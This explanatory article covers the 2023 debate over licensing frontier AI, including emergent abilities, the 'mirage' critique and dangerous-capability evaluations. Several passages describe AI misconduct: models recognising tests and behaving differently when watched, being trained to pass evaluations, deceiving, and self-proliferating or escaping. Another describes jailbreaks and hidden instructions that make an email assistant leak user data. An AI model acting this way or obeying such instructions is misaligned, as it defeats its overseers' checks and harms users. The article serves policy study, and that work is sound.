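# The unexpected-capabilities problem in 2023 proposals for licensing and regulating frontier AI

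## Up to May 2023: unforeseen abilities, first tests and first calls for a licence

The unexpected capabilities problem is the claim that dangerous abilities can arise in an AI model unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after deployment. The name comes from a July 2023 white paper, "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", in which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors gave the problem as one of three reasons for governments to oversee the most capable models before release. AI researchers had been writing about the underlying observation since at least early 2022. By the end of May 2023 a few organisations had run the first tests for dangerous abilities, and the head of a leading AI company had asked the United States Senate for a licensing agency.

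### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

The models concerned are foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, which a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many different tasks. Each model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Researchers call the average error the loss. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the total for one model is its training compute.

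If a developer increases compute, data and parameters together, a model's loss falls as a power law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared these three inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one limits what the others can do. For compute C, the power law is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of earlier models. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. A developer can therefore work out roughly what loss to expect from a given budget before spending it. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, thought this predictability was a large part of why companies kept building bigger models.

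Customers want a model to translate, write programs or do arithmetic, not to achieve a low loss, and the same paper found that these abilities improve much less regularly as models grow. Its clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On a language-understanding test where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

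The two patterns are compatible because the loss is an average over everything in the data. Three-digit sums are a tiny share of the data, so a model can go from failing at them to doing them well while the average barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

The addition figures include no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold gap, so they do not show whether the improvement within that range was sudden or gradual. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that the abilities were harmless, and argued by extension that harmful ones could appear at scale in the same way and be just as hard to anticipate.

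They also described a kind of surprise unrelated to model size. A foundation model accepts any input on any subject, so an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody happens to type a request that reveals it. For example, the makers of the fantasy game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for role-play, and players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The game still had the full range of GPT-3's abilities, although it appeared to have only one purpose. For a regulator, a decision made before training rests on weak evidence if abilities are hard to predict from smaller models, and so does a decision made before release if the finished model has undiscovered abilities.

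A few months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the term "emergent abilities". They counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating the performance of the smaller ones. They also asked whether further scaling would bring more such abilities. The definition makes no reference to danger, so it covers harmless abilities as well as harmful ones. It also does not strictly require a sudden jump in performance, although most people who adopted the word had one in mind. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came with a proposed measure of "breakthroughness" for identifying such jumps.

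Researchers have since disputed how to interpret both papers' results, and some argue that the jumps are an artefact of the tests' scoring methods. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, still devotes a section to whether emergent abilities exist. In the spring of 2023, however, people writing about AI policy commonly assumed that they did.

### Four tools

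The 2023 proposals drew on four ways that governments already deal with risky products. The lightest is registration, a duty to tell an authority that something exists. Registering a car, for example, tells the authority who owns it but doesn't certify that the owner drives well. A safety standard goes further and requires the maker to follow a specified practice, such as building ladders to a certain strength. After-the-fact enforcement applies once something has gone wrong, as when the buyer of a ladder that collapsed sues the company that made it.

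A driving licence is permission to drive on public roads, which an authority gives only after a test and can later take away. For AI, a deployment licence would be government permission to release a model widely, and a development licence would be permission to train it. In either case the developer would have to satisfy an official before acting, whereas under the other three tools it can go ahead on its own judgement and answer for the result.

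### The Senate hears a request for a licence

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

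In his opening statement, Altman said the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet, and called for audits by independent experts.

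Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence. Altman answered that the easiest way to decide would be a threshold of training compute, though the figure would have to change over time and might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to carry out. Speaking off the cuff, he suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create novel biological agents.

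Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. In reply, Altman narrowed his proposal considerably. He conceded that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but wanted one as the technology approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. His case for a licence thus rested mainly on how powerful he expected later systems to be, and less on the possibility of surprises. He did tell Senator Josh Hawley, however, that he expected OpenAI to find things it did not understand and to have to pause.

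Marcus came closer to addressing the unexpected capabilities problem. He wanted a review like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, showing outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms. He gave the example of Auto-GPT. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, an outside programmer had built this open-source software, which gave the system access to source code and the internet. Marcus thought its security consequences were hard to predict. Reviewers at release would have had to foresee what outsiders would build later. He therefore asked for checks before and after release, with an agency able to recall products.

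Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. IBM favoured what she called precision regulation, with strict rules for risky uses of AI and none for the technology itself. She said she did not think a new agency should regulate the technology, and when asked about licences for AI tools, she would say only "some of them, potentially, yes". Later, when Senator Cory Booker questioned her, she accepted that a specialised agency might one day be needed. Hirono objected that a tool that writes jokes can also write material for election fraud, so a regulator cannot tell from a list of risky uses which models to watch.

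Hawley distrusted agencies because he thought they usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to oversee. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance when a foreign actor produces misinformation in bulk and no single item does measurable damage. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is itself a powerful tool. Fear of a lawsuit makes a company careful about harms it can foresee, but it has less effect when the company does not know what its product can do.

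Senator Lindsey Graham compared ladders with nuclear power plants. Ladders have manufacturing standards, and a buyer can sue the maker of a bad one, but nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Graham thought AI should be treated like the power plant, and Altman agreed. Altman also warned against rules that OpenAI could afford to follow but a small company could not, and Marcus warned against rules that only kept small competitors out. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, said the companies would outmaneuver any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

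### What there was to test

A licence depends on a test that an applicant can fail. On 24 May, eight days after the hearing, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* what such tests could look like and what decisions should depend on the results. The 21 authors, including Anderljung, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They started from the premise that developers could end up with a model skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without having sought any of these skills, and cited 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues in support.

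Shevlane and colleagues considered only extreme risks, which they defined as harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Very few existing tests covered risks on this scale. They listed nine abilities to look for and said the list was incomplete.

| Ability | What it would involve |
|---|---|
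| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, evading detection, planting subtle bugs in code |
| Deception | Constructing believable falsehoods, predicting the effect of a lie, keeping track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence |
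| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for example through usable instructions for a bioweapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles and unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, including dangerous ones, or making the people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Telling whether it is in training, under test or in use, which would allow it to behave differently in each case |
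| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its local environment, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems |

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm. The authors left the question of whether it would do so of its own accord to what they called alignment evaluations, which they expected to be harder to build. Until those existed, they recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued aims its developer did not intend.

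A little testing of this kind had already happened. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's skill in cybersecurity operations and whether it could buy certain chemical compounds. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release.

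Shevlane and colleagues wanted results like these to inform four kinds of decision. The first is how to train a model. Before a large run, the developer would test its earlier and smaller models for warning signs and try to forecast how the new one will turn out, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, it would delay or pause, find out where the ability came from, and then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. The second is how to deploy the model, ideally in stages, from a few users to many as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing would continue after release, because users discover new ways of prompting a model and developers keep updating it and connecting it to new tools. The third is what to report to other companies, regulators and the public, and the fourth is how heavily to guard the model against thieves, disloyal staff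 and the model's own actions.

Most of this was advice to companies, but two passages sketched rules that an outside body could impose. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing a frontier model before deployment, including the time that outside researchers and auditors get with it. They also suggested that in "mature governance regimes" a developer might need approval from an external auditor or a regulator before starting a potentially risky training run. That is in substance a development licence, although they did not use the term. For the nearer future, they asked policymakers to require external audits and to use the rules on deployment to keep models posing extreme risks off the market.

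Approving training runs in advance is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise. An auditor who has to decide before training starts can examine only smaller models and forecasts based on them, and an emergent ability is by definition one that smaller models lack. The paper's limitations section includes this problem, noting that some abilities emerge only at greater scale and that this makes the analysis much harder. The more one expects abilities to emerge this way, the less a permit issued in advance can be based on evidence about the model in question. A refusal would have to be based on precaution. Tests during and after training avoid this problem because they examine the model itself.

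Evaluations have other limits. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance on some problems, so a test in its first weeks would have underestimated its abilities. A model with enough situational awareness might behave well because it recognises the test. A company could also train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions checks, and the result would reveal little about the risk. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that people would trust a good result too much. They considered evaluation necessary but did not expect it to catch every extreme risk.

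### What the experts agreed on

By then there was some evidence of how widely specialists shared these views. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, had invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs", companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. Between 26 April and 8 May they received 51 replies, 25 of them from people at such labs. On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement. The ones that bear on unexpected abilities and on the role of the state drew these levels of support:

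| Practice for AGI labs | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 98.0% | 51 |
| Commission outside audits of models before deployment | 98.0% | 51 |
| Go on testing for dangerous abilities after deployment | 97.3% | 37 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous abilities appear | 92.2% | 51 |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 80.4% | 51 |
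| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 51 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 72.5% | 51 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing one | 56.8% | 37 |

Support was nearly unanimous for testing but lower for measures involving a government. Support for notifying a state body averaged 0.5 among lab respondents and 1.5 among academics, on a scale from −2 to 2, though with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues guessed that people hesitated over registering training runs because the statement did not specify which state body would receive the information.

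The percentages call for some caution. The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose the experts themselves and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They also suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised agreement, since it is easier to endorse audits in general than a particular auditor with a specific power to refuse approval. The survey is also not independent of the proposals that followed it. Of the 33 respondents who let the researchers publish their names, seven also co-wrote the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and Anderljung helped to write both the survey report and that paper. The survey does show that a fairly close-knit group of specialists, many of them employed by the companies in question, thought those companies should test for dangerous abilities.

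The survey did not cover whether the law should compel labs to act. Every statement described what a lab should do, and none mentioned a licence. In the United States, Graham told the witnesses that no statutory schemes existed to protect consumers from AI. Montgomery, who did not want a new agency, acknowledged in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record that no existing agency regulated the technology. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft. No statute required a test for dangerous abilities when ARC Evals tested GPT-4, and if OpenAI had released the model untested, no American regulator had the job of stopping it.

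## July 2023: the unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023, seven weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. They defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception. They wrote "could" because they wanted many of the rules to apply before anyone knew whether a particular model had such an ability.

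The 24 authors came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and the law firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld. According to the affiliations Anderljung and colleagues listed, four worked with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, and another worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Seven had also co-written the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing for dangerous abilities.

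*Frontier AI Regulation* states in a note under its author list that contributions ranged from writing to taking part in a workshop on a draft, and that being an author did not mean endorsing every claim or commit anyone's employer. Readers therefore can't assume that all 24 authors supported licensing, or that the paper represents the position of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Three of the 24, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, acknowledged in a short summary with the same title that having co-authors from AI companies would raise suspicions of bias towards those companies' interests, and called the suspicion healthy.

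Anderljung and colleagues state the unexpected capabilities problem in one sentence that combines three separate claims: a developer cannot forecast a model's abilities before training it, testers can miss abilities that the finished model already has, and people can add to its abilities after release. The claims rest on different evidence, and better science would affect each one differently.

### Forecasting abilities before training

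The forecasting claim starts from a pattern Ganguli and colleagues had described, in which a model's loss falls smoothly while particular abilities improve suddenly. As evidence, Anderljung and colleagues reprinted a chart by Wei and colleagues and named three abilities: modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. "Modular arithmetic", the kind used for clock faces, is probably a mistake, because the task in the chart consisted of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and Wei later called it "modified arithmetic".

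On the arithmetic task, performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, a family of Google models. Performance on the scrambled words and the Persian questions rose sharply at around the same model scale. The two arithmetic figures differ by a factor of about five, so a developer could not have predicted from GPT-3's results when LaMDA would improve. Wei and colleagues did not think an ability was tied to a fixed scale, since better training data, for example, might produce it with less compute.

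Their most telling case is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times the compute and without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. PaLM beat chance, so the developers' explanation was reasonable but wrong.

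Anderljung and colleagues added that progress on AI benchmarks had been faster than forecast. GPT-4, for example, had passed earlier models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, well ahead of forecasters' predictions. This shows that the forecasters were too cautious, but not that the scores were impossible to predict.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Three Stanford researchers had already challenged this evidence ten weeks before the white paper. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, released on 28 April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

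A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Schaeffer and colleagues supposed that the average loss per token for a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The chance of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that a scorer gives a mark only when all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent of each other, the chance of a mark is roughly p^L. For a long answer this stays near zero and then climbs steeply, although the model itself has been improving gradually all along.

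A task with ten steps works in the same way. If a model has to get every step right, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy on a single step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
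| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

When accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises from 8 to 9.5, but the success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%. Weaker models can look as if they cannot do the task at all. If a tester gives 100 such tasks to a model with a step accuracy of 0.6, the model will more likely than not fail them all. These figures assume that errors on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is a simplification. If a model's errors cluster on the same few hard tasks, it will complete more of the other tasks than the success rates in the table would predict.

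They tested the idea on real models. When they replaced the all-or-nothing score for GPT-3's multiplication and addition with a count of wrong, missing and surplus tokens, the sudden rise became gradual. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities Wei had marked as emergent appeared under just two scores: an exact match with the right answer, and a mark for ranking the correct option first in a multiple-choice question. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps under the multiple-choice score disappeared when they gave credit for the probability the model assigned to each option.

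Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability by changing how they scored small image-recognition networks. Larger networks were steadily better at classifying single handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several digits correctly in a row, the ability seemed to appear abruptly as network size increased.

The NeurIPS conference named the paper one of its outstanding papers of 2023, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Their conclusion was narrower than the paper's title. They wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims looked like mirages. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage existed only because of the programmers' choice of metric.

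Anderljung and colleagues responded in Appendix B of the white paper. They thought the analysis did not disprove emergence, and argued first that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People care how often a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a maths problem is right. They also argued that forecasters often don't know beforehand which continuous measure will predict the all-or-nothing result. If a model has to divide 12 by 4, an answer of 5 is numerically close to the correct answer, 3. An answer of 48 is much further off, but the model could reach it through a single mistake, multiplying instead of dividing. Two sensible measures could therefore rank these answers differently and lead to different forecasts for a larger model.

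The argument about what matters is right that a regulator can't ignore the change in the ten-step example just because a smoother measure exists. The model has gone from failing nine times out of ten to succeeding three times out of five. For dangerous tasks, however, partial success can matter too, because, as Shevlane and colleagues had pointed out, a user can sometimes supply an ability that the model lacks. A model that completes eight of an attack's ten steps may be useless to a novice but very useful to someone who can do the other two. In such a case, the gradual measure would give an earlier and better warning.

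A sharp rise can also be predictable. Anyone who knew that step accuracy would reach 0.95 could have calculated the 60% success rate in advance. The forecasting claim therefore depends on the argument about choosing the right continuous measure, and on how precisely a developer can project that measure. The projection has to be precise because errors compound over ten steps. A 1% error in the projected step accuracy becomes an error of about 10% in the success rate, and a developer who expected 0.90 instead of 0.95 would have predicted a success rate of 35%.

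On this point the appendix cites *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post by Wei, the 2022 emergence paper's lead author. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could and called the question open. He also described cases that a change of measure did not smooth out. The loss itself had a large kink when models converted text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds. Some partial-credit measures jumped at the same threshold as the strict ones.

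An outside scientist noticed the same gap, telling Quanta Magazine in February 2024 that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which measures would show a jump, or when. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump persists when researchers change the measure, the subset of questions and the prompt, and if they can find a mechanism behind it. The chart in the white paper has only one measure per task, so it can't settle on its own whether a jump is emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed suddenly at the same time, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. But those measures included word length and vocabulary, and the models were small, so the result is limited evidence about dangerous abilities in large models.

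In July 2023, nobody had shown that strict scores were unpredictable in principle, but there was no reliable way to predict them. Dangerous abilities were even harder to forecast. Forecasting them requires comparable scores from a series of smaller models, but according to Anderljung and colleagues, testers relied largely on ad hoc qualitative methods.

### Missing an ability in a finished model

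A developer who could forecast the score on every existing test would still know nothing about abilities nobody had thought to test. BIG-Bench has over 200 tasks, but Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test for everything a foundation model might do well. They quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things the model can do.

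The paper's examples come mostly from users. One user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction in an undocumented way, years after OpenAI first deployed the model. This was a fault rather than a dangerous ability, but it shows how long odd behavior can go unnoticed in a heavily used product.

Testing can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack might succeed with different prompts or on another attempt. More testers and more time make a missed ability less likely but do not rule it out. If wide use is the best way to find out what a model can do, keeping the model off the market also delays the discovery of its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers had learned much about the limits of their models by releasing them to subsets of users, which exposes fewer people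 to unexpected harm.

More testing helps less if the model behaves differently during the tests. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that machine learning systems are known to sometimes behave differently in use than in testing. For instance, a system can act unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on. They worried most about dangerous behaviour that first appears after release, which they considered a long-run possibility. They cited mainly theoretical work for it, so in 2023 this part of the testing claim had much less support than the part about the number of possible tasks.

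### Adding abilities after release

A post-deployment enhancement is a change after release that raises what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues listed five kinds, with an example of each:

| Enhancement | What somebody does | Example in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on data for a particular task | Using labelled examples of common propaganda tactics to make a model that detects propaganda |
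| Chain-of-thought prompting | Tells the model to work through a problem in steps | Adding "Let's think step by step" after a question |
| External tool use | Lets the model use other software | Giving it a calculator and a search engine |
| Automated prompt engineering | Has a language model write and try out many prompts | Showing a model some inputs and outputs and asking what the instruction was |
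| Foundation model programs | Builds the model into a larger program | LangChain, a framework for developing such programs |

Chain-of-thought prompting is the easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a train has 8 carriages with 46 seats each, and 59 seats are taken. A model that has to reply with only the number of free seats must produce 309 straight away. If the user changes only the prompt, asking the model to think step by step, it can first write that 8 × 46 = 368, and then that 368 − 59 = 309. A language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written, so after writing 368 it only has to subtract 59.

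The benefit depends on the size of the model. Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting overtook ordinary prompting only at about 10^23 FLOP. Similarly, in one set of experiments, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at about 10^23 FLOP. Another team soon got smaller models with a different design to follow instructions, so the threshold was not fixed. Still, a developer who tried either technique on a small model might have dismissed it and then underestimated what users could do with a large one.

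Of the five enhancements, only fine-tuning necessarily changes the model's parameters. In the seat example, the model could arguably multiply and subtract from the start, and the better prompt brought out that ability. The example therefore supports the testing claim as much as the claim about growth, and Anderljung and colleagues used step-by-step prompting as an example of both a discovery by users and a way to improve a released model. By contrast, connecting a model to a search engine lets the combined system find information that the model never had.

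Whether a technique is already known matters more to a tester. All five were known in July 2023, so a careful tester could have tried them before release, but no tester can try a technique that has not been invented yet or connect a tool that does not exist. Anderljung and colleagues compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. They observed that most of the tools models could use had been designed for people, and expected that companies might start designing tools for models, which would speed up the gains. A system can therefore improve a good deal after release even if the underlying model does not change.

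### If forecasting improves

Anderljung and colleagues thought forecasting could improve. They hoped researchers might find scaling laws that would let developers predict dangerous abilities from a model's training data, algorithm and compute. They also wanted developers to experiment on small versions of a model before training a large one, and called for more research into prediction.

If that research succeeded, the forecasting claim would no longer hold for the abilities the research covered. The claim about testing would still hold, because forecasters can project only abilities that someone has defined and measured, and their data would also be wrong if models behaved differently under test. The claim about growth after release would be weakened least, because a forecast made before training has to assume some set of prompts and tools. A better science could estimate how much the known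 ones add, but it would have little evidence about the unknown ones. Evidence of unexpected capabilities would then matter less in deciding whether to train a model and more in deciding whether to release it and what the developer does afterwards.

A surprising ability is not necessarily dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that no existing broadly capable model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, and noted that in some cases testers had looked for them. Their examples of sudden improvement were arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

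Anderljung and colleagues came closest to an example of a dangerous unexpected capability in chemistry. One group of researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. But the system performed only one task, so it fell outside the definition of a frontier model, and the researchers had asked it for poisons. Another group gave a language model access to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that in some cases it would outline and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues took such results as signs that such abilities were starting to emerge.

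The case for regulation thus rested on models that did not yet exist. Anderljung and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough to qualify. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called this probability ambiguous but high enough to justify targeted rules, and accepted that the next models might be less risky than they feared.

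## July 2023: the deployment safety and proliferation problems

Anderljung and colleagues gave two further reasons for regulation. They argued that it is hard to keep a deployed model from causing harm, by misuse or by accident (the deployment safety problem), and that models and their abilities spread quickly, through open release, reproduction or theft (the proliferation problem). A developer could face both problems even if it knew everything its model could do.

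### Harm after deployment

Developers train a model on examples and ratings rather than writing out rules for its behavior. They cannot specify everything they want from the model or guarantee that it will comply in situations the training did not cover, so it can do harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem.

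Stanford University's Alpaca, a small chatbot from March 2023, provides a mild example. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Alpaca* that their model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974, even though nobody had tried to get a false answer. A similar error in advice about a drug dose could injure someone.

Developers guard against deliberate misuse mainly by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found wordings that get past the refusals, known as jailbreaking. An outsider can also hide instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. These instructions could make an email assistant send its user's private data to the attacker. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that refusals help and that the methods were improving, but doubted that the methods would become reliable in new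 situations.

A refusal rate that sounds high can still be too low, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who finds a wording that works can share it, so the next person may need only one attempt. But a developer who can see the requests may notice the repeated failures and close the account.

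Even a model that obeyed its developer perfectly could still be used for harm, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer cannot see. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of persuasive writing, which a company can use in its internal communications and a propagandist can use for disinformation. An edited photograph of a person may be part of an art project that the person agreed to, or it may be harassment.

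Senators Hawley and Blumenthal gave another example in a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, about its language model LLaMA. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A fraudster could use such a note, but a bank could also use it to train staff to recognise fraud, and a developer who blocks the request stops both. Anderljung and colleagues observed that nearly all attempts to prevent bad uses of AI also hinder good ones. A more capable model would not remove this trade-off, because the request often doesn't include the user's purpose.

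The evidence for this problem was more direct than the evidence for unexpected dangerous abilities. People were already getting around the safeguards of released models, and the senators' letter mentions ChatGPT's use in malware, phishing and financial fraud. Anderljung and colleagues had to extrapolate how severe the harm would be once models could do more.

### Costly to train, cheap to use

The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues noted, however, that frontier models seldom ran on consumer machines and usually needed specialised hardware, which users could rent through the cloud. Smaller models could run on consumer machines, and one programmer had run the two smallest versions of LLaMA on a laptop.

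The high cost of training a frontier model also makes regulation easier, because only a handful of companies can afford it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that if millions of people could afford to train one, governments might have to put more effort into regulating its use and defending against its misuse. Their proposals thus assumed that training would stay expensive.

A model or its abilities can reach new users by three routes. First, the developer may release the model openly, so that anyone can download its parameters (weights). Anderljung and colleagues called this open-sourcing, even when a licence restricts use. Second, another developer may train a model that performs as well, which commonly happened within one to two years of an announcement. The technical barriers were often low because many of the best models used simple techniques and freely available data. Third, someone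 may steal the model, even before it is deployed, so deciding not to release it does not by itself prevent its spread.

The white paper supports the claim of rapid spread with five cases. They differ in what spread and who obtained it:

| Case | Time given in the white paper | What spread | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Immediate | The model itself | Anyone, by the developer's choice |
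| LLaMA | About 1 week | The model itself | Anyone, against the developer's terms |
| ChatGPT to Alpaca | About 3 months | A weaker imitation | A university team, then anyone who followed its recipe |
| GPT-3 to Gopher | About 7 months | A method | Another large AI laboratory |
| AlphaFold 2 to OpenFold | About 2 years | A method, then an open model | Researchers, then anyone |

The chip company NVIDIA described StyleGAN, a generator of photorealistic faces, in December 2018 and released it in February 2019. Its proliferation was "immediate" by definition, because the time is counted from when the developer gave the model away. The case is better evidence of misuse after release, since investigators found fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces later that year. But StyleGAN only makes images of a certain kind, so it doesn't meet the definition of a frontier model.

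According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the article the white paper cites for the case, Meta offered LLaMA on 24 February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A download link appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). Users soon put copies on other sites, and Meta filed takedown requests. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had been described as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

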